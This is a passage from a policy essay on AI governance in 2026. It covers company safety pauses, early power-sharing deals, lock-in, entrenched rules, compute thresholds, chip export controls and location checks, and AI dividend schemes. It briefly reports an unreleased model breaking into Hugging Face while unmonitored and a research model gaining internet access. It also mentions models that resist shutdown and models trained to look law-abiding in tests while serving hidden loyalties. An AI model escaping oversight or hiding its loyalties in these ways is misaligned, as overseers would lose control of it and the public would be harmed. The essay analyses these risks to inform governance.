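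The other leading developers also made their promises depend on what competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. But some revisions added protections. In September 2025 DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that could manipulate people or resist being shut down.

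OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought its framework, mostly written in 2023, no longer suited its systems. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks.

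OpenAI's corporate structure is a better test of outside control. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 it announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control. Former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Talks with both offices, which could have taken the company to court, led OpenAI to agree that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on those terms in October 2025.

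OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. Chief executive Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of many AGI companies. Removing it assumes that power will stay dispersed. If power instead becomes concentrated in OpenAI, the public will have lost the cap when it would have been worth most, although the nonprofit's shares would also rise in value.

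### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also held back when no law required it. In August OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

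On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading doesn't show that investors will tolerate a longer pause.

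These episodes show that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence that promises bind companies. Anthropic paused nine months after deleting its promise to pause, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The Astra case is more encouraging, because OpenAI had a written threshold, declared that its model had crossed it, and slowed down.

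Modest promises may be easier to keep. Anthropic set a non-binding goal of building a system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought achievable, and it judged for itself whether it had met that goal.

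Both companies now say they want rules that also bind their competitors, which is what a firm would want if it broke promises mainly for fear of falling behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They say their September pause had "a real competitive cost". But they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

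### Making a deal before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to compress decades of progress into years. One reason is that people won't deliberate any faster. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Another is that rivals who don't know which of them will win may all prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble.

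A small model helps to test this. Suppose two rivals are competing for a prize of 100, and each values a share at its square root, so that going from nothing to half matters more than going from half to everything. A rival with a chance *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share of at least

100*p*<sup>2</sup>.

With even odds, each side will accept as little as 25 out of 100, so many deals are possible. If one side's chance rises to 90%, it will demand at least 81, leaving at most 19 for the other. At 99%, it will leave at most 2. A deal is still possible at all these odds, so it is too strong to say that one can be made "only before" power shifts, but the most the weaker side can get falls almost to nothing.

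Early deals can also fail. If both sides believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64, and no division can satisfy both. Better information about who is ahead might then make a deal easier. Rivals who agree early on equal shares still face time inconsistency, because the winner can gain 50 by breaking the agreement. The weaker side therefore needs to hold something the winner will still want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which could serve this purpose.

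In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht disagrees about the timing. He argues that good policy on superintelligence will become possible only after human-level AI is in wide use, when voters care about it and experts can see what comes next. Until then, he would protect governments' ability to make good decisions, for example by preparing for job losses and keeping access to AI widespread. His argument assumes that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and he does not apply it to people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. In a slow takeoff, negotiators could follow his advice and leave most of the details until later, but in a fast one they may not get another chance, so they would need to settle at least who gets a share and who gets a vote.

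### Lock-in

If an early deal fails, people may not get another chance, because the result could be locked in, meaning extremely hard to reverse. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

One argument that AGI could make institutions last longer starts with why they change or collapse today. Leaders die, their successors want different things, subordinates rebel, and outsiders invade. AGI could remove each of these causes. Computers can store an AI's goals exactly, and error correction can keep the copies from drifting. If a new situation raised doubts about what the founders had wanted, the institution could consult an AI that preserved their values in detail. AI systems with the same goals could do the work of officials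 and soldiers who might otherwise rebel, and copies kept far apart could survive a disaster. Outside enemies would remain a threat unless the institution had uncontested economic and military power.

This shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. It depends on people being able to give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably, and on someone achieving dominance and wanting to keep it. Dominance is most plausible in the fast and concentrated scenario, though a group of states could also agree to create such an institution.

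William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that several developments this century could have permanent effects, including institutions enforced by AGI and the first settlement of space. If he is right, lock-in doesn't require a dictator, because a well-meaning constitution that AI enforced perfectly would also preserve its drafters' mistakes.

### Flexible rules or entrenched ones?

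Rules that are easy to change work well when power is dispersed, because many parties can spot an error and none can rewrite the rules alone. If one party gains control, it can use the same flexibility to change any rule that constrains it. In Hungary, the Fidesz party won just over half the vote in 2010 but two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution with a new one that took effect in 2012. After using flexible rules to take control, Fidesz entrenched many of its own policies in laws that only another two-thirds majority could change.

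Entrenching rules from the start can also protect harmful ones. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. The drafters entrenched that clause to hold an agreement together, as treaty negotiators might do with a clause on AI.

A common answer is to entrench procedures and rights but leave technical details adjustable. Similarly, two-thirds of both chambers can amend most of Germany's constitution, but no majority can abolish its protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. An AI law could let an agency change a compute threshold within weeks, while making rules on elections, access to the courts and publication of test results very hard to alter. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed before new rules take effect would suit changes to those procedures, but it would be far too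 slow for the threshold.

However, a government could undermine a protected procedure by changing the details. If it can't abolish inspections, for example, it could raise the threshold until no model needed one. Any change that removes most of the covered models from the law should have to pass the same harder test as a change to the procedures. The power to amend needs the strongest protection, because later majorities can repair almost any other mistake if they can still learn what is going wrong and vote to change it.

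### How many keys?

Drafters can also require several independent bodies to approve a change. Suppose three bodies decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving a bad change and a 20% chance of blocking a good one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 1% |
| Two of three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 1% | 49% |

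The right number of keys depends on the decision. Halting a training run is usually easier to undo than releasing a dangerous model, so one key might be enough to stop a run, with two or three needed to resume it. Letting one body halt training would also cause many unnecessary halts, so a halt that only one body wants should end within days. The right number also depends on how independent the bodies are. If all three rely on advice from the same company's AI, they may make the same mistake, or the company may in effect hold every key.

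*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this idea to a project in which the US government takes over AGI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the people measuring the risks would be separate from those managing them. The board's veto would be weak if the president could dismiss its members at will, so Congress would also have to protect their jobs. Anthropic has taken a smaller step in the same direction. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the company can still revise the policy that grants these powers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*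 (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July, was the fourth revision since the February rewrite.

### Emergency powers and law-following AI

A government facing a runaway model can't wait for three bodies to deliberate. Emergency powers should therefore cover specific acts, such as disconnecting a data centre, and never include changing the constitution or postponing an election. They should also become harder to renew over time. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days at first. Parliament can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60%. Requiring a larger majority for later extensions would restrain a government that had lost public support, but not one that could intimidate most of parliament.

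Written limits on power also depend on people who will refuse to break them. If AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers, that protection disappears unless the AI also refuses. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order otherwise, and that governments be especially careful to use only such agents. This could preserve some of the resistance that a would-be dictator faces today, and would be useful in all four scenarios. But it has to be in place early, because a leader who already commands obedient AI has no reason to replace it. Inspectors would also need ways to detect hidden loyalties, since a developer could train a model to obey the law in tests and serve someone else later.

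Law-following AI also can't protect people from someone who changes the law first. After a takeover like the one in Hungary, it would enforce the new rules just as it had the old ones. To prevent this, it would have to check whether lawmakers had followed the required procedure, and refuse to enforce the law if they hadn't. Judges do this now, and people can appeal their rulings or replace the judges over time. If every government AI made the same judgement about which laws were valid, the AI's developers would gain much of the power that the entrenched rules were meant to keep from any one group.

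## Does compute governance work in every scenario?

Compute governance regulates AI through the specialised chips that train and run it. This helps because an agency can't inspect a developer it doesn't know about, and an AI model is a file, which is easy to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is unlike any other input to AI because a chip can be in only one place at a time, officials can count it, and a seller can refuse to supply it. People can copy algorithms and datasets without anyone noticing. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines it depends on the Dutch firm ASML to supply. Training a leading model is also expensive, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can do it, and only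 once or twice a year.

Governments have four main tools. Reporting thresholds make the developers of the largest models identify themselves. Export controls restrict who may buy chips. Checks on cloud customers reveal who is renting computing power, and checks built into chips could reveal where the chips are or how they are being used.

### How a threshold decays

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue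 above $500 million. New York's law uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The United States has no federal reporting threshold because President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that set one. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a month.

These numbers decay because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a capability takes *C* FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes only

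*C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Years from now | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP needed if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |

A threefold annual gain in software efficiency is close to the best-known historical estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to 14 months). A tenfold annual gain now looks realistic too, at least at Anthropic, where Cotra's calculation from METR's report implied that software was improving two to three times as fast as before. Because the gains compound, doubling the pace turns a threefold annual improvement into a ninefold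 one, and tripling it gives 27-fold. Other developers may take a while to learn the same methods.

Developers are also training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. It warns that enforcement could strain governments and burden a growing number of developers.

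These two trends call for opposite corrections. If legislators worry about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall each year as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If they worry about unexpected abilities in the largest models, the threshold should rise with the largest training run so far, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. One number can't serve both purposes, so a law that tells an agency to keep its threshold up to date should specify which purpose the threshold serves.

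### Getting round the number

A model can also become more capable after training if its users give it more compute for each problem, which lets it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might then match one above it. The gains are limited, since a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. A threshold that counted compute at the time of use would depend on what each customer was doing, which is much harder to regulate. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for initial training and adding a second, smaller one.

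Developers can also build on other people's training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs and reaches comparable ability with far less compute. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute. Someone who fine-tuned a published model to help with cyberattacks might therefore stay far below any legal threshold if the law counted only the compute they added.

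When a training run is split over several sites, its total compute may be well above the threshold while each data centre's operator sees only part of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that regulators may miss such a run unless they can add up compute across separate clusters and over time.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks weaknesses like these undermine the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that thresholds written into law are likely to fail.

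Defenders of compute governance accept much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. It recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, followed by tests of what they can do and estimates of the harm they might cause. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also treats the threshold as one tool among several. Compute suits the role of first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

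The defenders' reply works better for harmless models above the threshold, which later tests can clear at modest expense, than for dangerous models below it, which nobody is obliged to test. A filter therefore also needs a way to catch dangerous models below the threshold. The EU's Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold, but California's law has no equivalent provision.

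### Four years of export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules, but its policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. In January 2026 the government eased its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and began reviewing applications to sell it to China case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Congressional records in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) show that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips and received approval for about a quarter of them.

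Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling, but it exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

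Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. One unit is roughly a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so the limit is about 760 H100 chips. Like a training threshold, this limit becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If efficiency triples each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under five months. If it grows tenfold each year, they could do so in four days.

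A customer might also rent slightly less than the limit from several unconnected operators. If it used all their chips for one training run, the data centres might count as linked, but the operators might not know. Another gap is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs such systems and also trains language models. An inspector would therefore need to check how a customer uses rented chips, as well as who the customer is, to tell whether the exemption applies.

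Evidence suggests that large numbers of restricted chips are being smuggled into China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country (reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, or roughly as many as the US government licensed. A private firm's estimate of a secret trade could be badly wrong, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

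It is harder to tell what the controls have achieved, because nobody knows how good Chinese AI would be without them. They do seem to have made the best chips scarce in China, since Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, bought them from smugglers and applied for many licences. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so the rule seems to matter to the industry.

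China's government has also been restricting imports. By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips taking over the home market. Export controls probably encouraged this. A control that slows a rival now but speeds up its chip industry is more useful if takeoff comes soon than if it takes fifteen years.

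### Checking where a chip is

In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three more measures to the annual US defence bill. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips abroad. None was law yet. The head of an advocacy group quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65%.

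The most demanding way to track a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

150 × *t* kilometres

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from it, so it can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, unless someone extracts the key. The method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that has gone missing. A chip that stops answering might be in a smuggler's warehouse or merely unplugged, so an inspector would still have to go and look.

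In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Honest customers will probably comply, but smugglers have a strong incentive to remove the software, so checks built into the hardware would be more reliable.

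The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections or companies' own declarations instead of location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" inspections, which could give a data centre time to move its chips. Nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and Rehman would press the department to move much faster.

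Methods for checking what a chip is doing are less mature. A chip might keep a signed record of its work, which inspectors could compare with what its owner had declared. It might also be designed not to work in clusters above a certain size, or to have connections too slow for large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers such limits increasingly hard to enforce and recommends them only alongside tracking of total compute.

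### How the tools fare in the four scenarios

No government has tried these tools in any of the four scenarios, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Tool | Slow, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Fast, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Poor after a few years, because small developers fall below it | Fair, though officials already know the main developers | Poor, because followers need less compute each month | Poor, because it identifies the leader but not what the leader is doing |
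| Export controls | Fair until other countries make their own chips | Mixed, because they also protect the leading firms | Fair if already in force | Poor against a leader at home |
| Checks on cloud customers | Good until small clusters are enough | Fair, because the leading firms may own the clouds | Good if providers can cut off a customer quickly | Poor, because the leader uses its own data centres |
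| Location and usage checks | Good for large clusters | Good if outsiders can see the results | Good if already installed | Fair if installed early, but dangerous in the leader's hands |

Most policies hold up better if AI progress is slow, but a fixed compute threshold has more time to become outdated. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a job that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which a single H100 could do in seven weeks. Efficiency might improve more slowly if AI progress stalled, but even if it only doubled each year, after ten years a hundred H100s could do the job in a month. Chip controls can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for a decade. They can delay its spread while people prepare defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

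In a fast takeoff, the leading models will be so far above any compute threshold that the exact number hardly matters. If only one or two companies lead, a law could name them instead. It will be harder to see what is happening inside those companies. A laboratory whose AI is improving its own software might make great progress through thousands of experiments, none of them large enough to report. Usage checks on the laboratory's chips could reveal that it had moved most of them from serving customers to research. A threshold for single training runs wouldn't detect that shift, and export controls wouldn't affect it.

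The tools also differ in how quickly they take effect. An export ban stops future purchases but leaves every installed chip running, so it might make little difference in an 18-month takeoff that began the same day. A cloud provider could cut off a customer within hours, although the November rule gives existing arrangements 90 days. A cloud cutoff doesn't work on a developer that owns its data centre. Usage checks can give early warning, but only if engineers have already installed them.

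### Who would control the controls?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that compute governance could centralise control over an increasingly important technology, and recommends confining it to specialised AI chips and the largest risks. Export controls centralise control by design because they favour companies in the country that imposes them, as the November rule does by exempting American firms. This helps keep dangerous systems away from a hostile state. But if the main danger comes from an American company or the American government, the same rule strengthens that company or government.

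*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests letting developers have the latest chips only if they accept oversight. This would be a strong incentive as long as many companies want the chips and few can make them. Whoever grants access could also use that power to punish critics or protect a favourite, so the conditions should be public and companies that are refused should be able to appeal.

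Chips that outsiders can switch off carry the greatest risk. In a fast and dispersed takeoff, a remote switch might stop a runaway system in someone else's data centre. But a leader who controlled the switches could shut down every rival, and a hacker who stole the keys could shut down hospitals. Location checks are much safer because they only report where a chip is. Governments can therefore adopt them without accepting a remote switch.

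A register of chips and the ability to verify their use should remain useful whether a threshold later rises or falls, and whether regulators care most about training, research or misuse by customers. A list of restricted chip models or risky countries goes out of date much faster, and so does a numerical threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> or 12 million. But even a register becomes less useful as countries outside it make more chips, or as dangerous capabilities come to require only a few chips.

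A register also takes time to fill. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and only new chips carry location checks. After *t* years, the share that carry them, ignoring chips that wear out, is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*</sup>,

which is 50% after one year and 75% after two. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department takes the full year to impose the requirement, half the chips in the countries it covers could still be without these checks at the end of 2028.

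## Would AI dividends pay out in every scenario?

If AI does most work, wages may shrink while profits grow. Companies, legislators and economists have therefore proposed AI dividends, which are regular payments to the public from AI profits. The proposals differ mainly in where the money would come from.

### Where the money would come from

A company that signs a windfall clause promises to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes brackets like those of an income tax, but with profits measured relative to world economic output.

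| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion and 20% of profit above that, for a total of about $488 billion, or roughly $49 for each of ten billion people. If the firm had, in 2019, a 1% chance of earning that much in 2060, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in expected present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this low expected cost makes the promise compatible with directors' duties to shareholders under American law. They compare it to stock options, which can be cheap when a company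 grants them and worth billions later.

The brackets start very high. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a firm that earned $1.2 trillion in a year, far more than any company ever has, would owe only about $11 billion.

A public fund would own shares in AI companies and pass on the returns. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would create such a fund by taking half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax. The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), and a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American a little over $1,000.

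Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that could also invest in firms that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) values that stake at about $42.6 billion. That is $125 per American, which would pay about $6 a year at the payout rate in Sanders's bill.

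Governments could also tax AI. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) works out which taxes suit each stage of automation. Taxes on wages now raise much of governments' revenue, but as labour's share of income falls toward zero, so does the most they can raise. If that share fell from 60% to 10%, for example, a 40% tax on wages would raise 4% of output instead of 24%.

While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, including the AI services that households buy. A token tax, charged on the units of text or images that AI generates, fits this approach if businesses are exempt. They would mostly save taxes on computers and robots for later, because those taxes discourage useful investment. But a government can tax monopoly profits heavily at any stage, since investors would have invested even for a smaller return.

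In the later stage, autonomous AI systems might use most of the economy's output for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption would miss it. The government would then have to tax AI's capital directly, much as a forester decides how much to cut each year and how much to leave growing. Korinek and Lockwood's best annual rate is

τ = 1 − β<sup>σ</sup> × *R*<sup>σ−1</sup>,

where β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, *R* is the factor by which untaxed AI capital grows each year, and σ measures how readily people postpone consumption. With β = 0.96 and σ = 1, the rate is 4%. With σ = 0.5 and capital growing by 20% a year, it is about 11%. The calculation assumes that someone can still make the AI systems pay.

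Some plans would pay only after AI had visibly harmed employment. Alex Bores, while running for Congress in New York, proposed a dividend that would start if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) lists a token tax, company shares and changes to the tax code as the dividend's funding sources. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different responses to unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level, and considers a basic income only at the last of these. In an essay of the same name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests funding a basic income with taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to create the tax base.

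The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the most generous dividend. In this scenario, countries limit growth with tradable permits for compute, and the proceeds fund a Citizen's Dividend. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $1 million per person by 2035. For 340 million people that is $340 trillion, more than eleven times what the United States now produces in a year. The AI Futures Project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

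### From $88 to $26,500

Suppose the United States took 20% of AI profits and divided the money equally among 340 million people. If the economy produces *Y* a year and AI profits are a share *s* of that, each person gets

0.2 × *s* × *Y* / 340 million.

| Annual output | AI profits as a share of output | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 0.5% | $88 |
| $30 trillion | 10% | $1,765 |
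| $90 trillion | 0.5% | $265 |
| $90 trillion | 50% | About $26,500 |

The largest payment is 300 times the smallest. Tripling the economy accounts for only a factor of three, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from the growth in profits' share. A country could therefore become very rich through AI and still pay a tiny dividend.

A government that promises people a percentage of AI profits can keep its promise in any of these futures, but people can't count on a payment of any particular size. If it promises a fixed sum instead, the treasury bears the risk that profits will be too low to fund it. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A 20% levy on AI profits would raise that much only if those profits reached $20.4 trillion, over two-thirds of current economic output.

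The calculation also assumes that the government needs the levy for nothing else. If AI lowers wages, it will also lower income tax revenue, and ministers will look for other money to pay for schools and hospitals.

### What happened in Alaska and Norway

That competition for money has already happened in Alaska, which has saved part of its oil revenue in a public fund since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Fortune (2026) puts the fund at $91 billion. The dividend fell from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 for 2026. The fund now also helps pay for the state budget.

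Alaska law was supposed to set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 payment, leaving $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula couldn't oblige the legislature to pay. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so the savings survived while politicians have fought over the size of the payment every year since the ruling.

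The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect of the dividend on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because people spend the money locally, which creates jobs. But the payment is only one or two thousand dollars, so the study is weak evidence of how people would behave if they lived on a dividend.

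Norway's oil fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, for a population of about 5.6 million. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that the fund pays for public services instead of sending people cash. A guideline limits what the government normally spends from the fund to about 3% of its value a year. The fund invests only abroad, so its income doesn't depend on Norway's industries.

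Both funds are far larger per person than anything now planned for AI. Alaska's holds about $123,000 per resident. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $42 trillion, while Sanders's fund would start with $7 trillion and OpenAI's gift would provide $0.04 trillion. Both funds also began with oil, and oil fields can't move abroad. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from industries like oil for the comparison to work. An AI company can move its headquarters or profits abroad, and its value depends on staff who can resign.

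Trials of regular cash payments have tested larger sums. In an American trial whose results Eva Vivalt and colleagues published in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The larger payment reduced employment by about two percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Early results from a smaller pilot in Stockton, California, were more encouraging and suggested lower unemployment, less debt and better emotional wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

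A small drop in working hours would matter much less if AI were doing most of the work. The trials can't show what happens when everyone receives payments and few people expect to earn a wage again. They also don't test who would fund the payments, since outside funders supplied the money.

### If AI earns little

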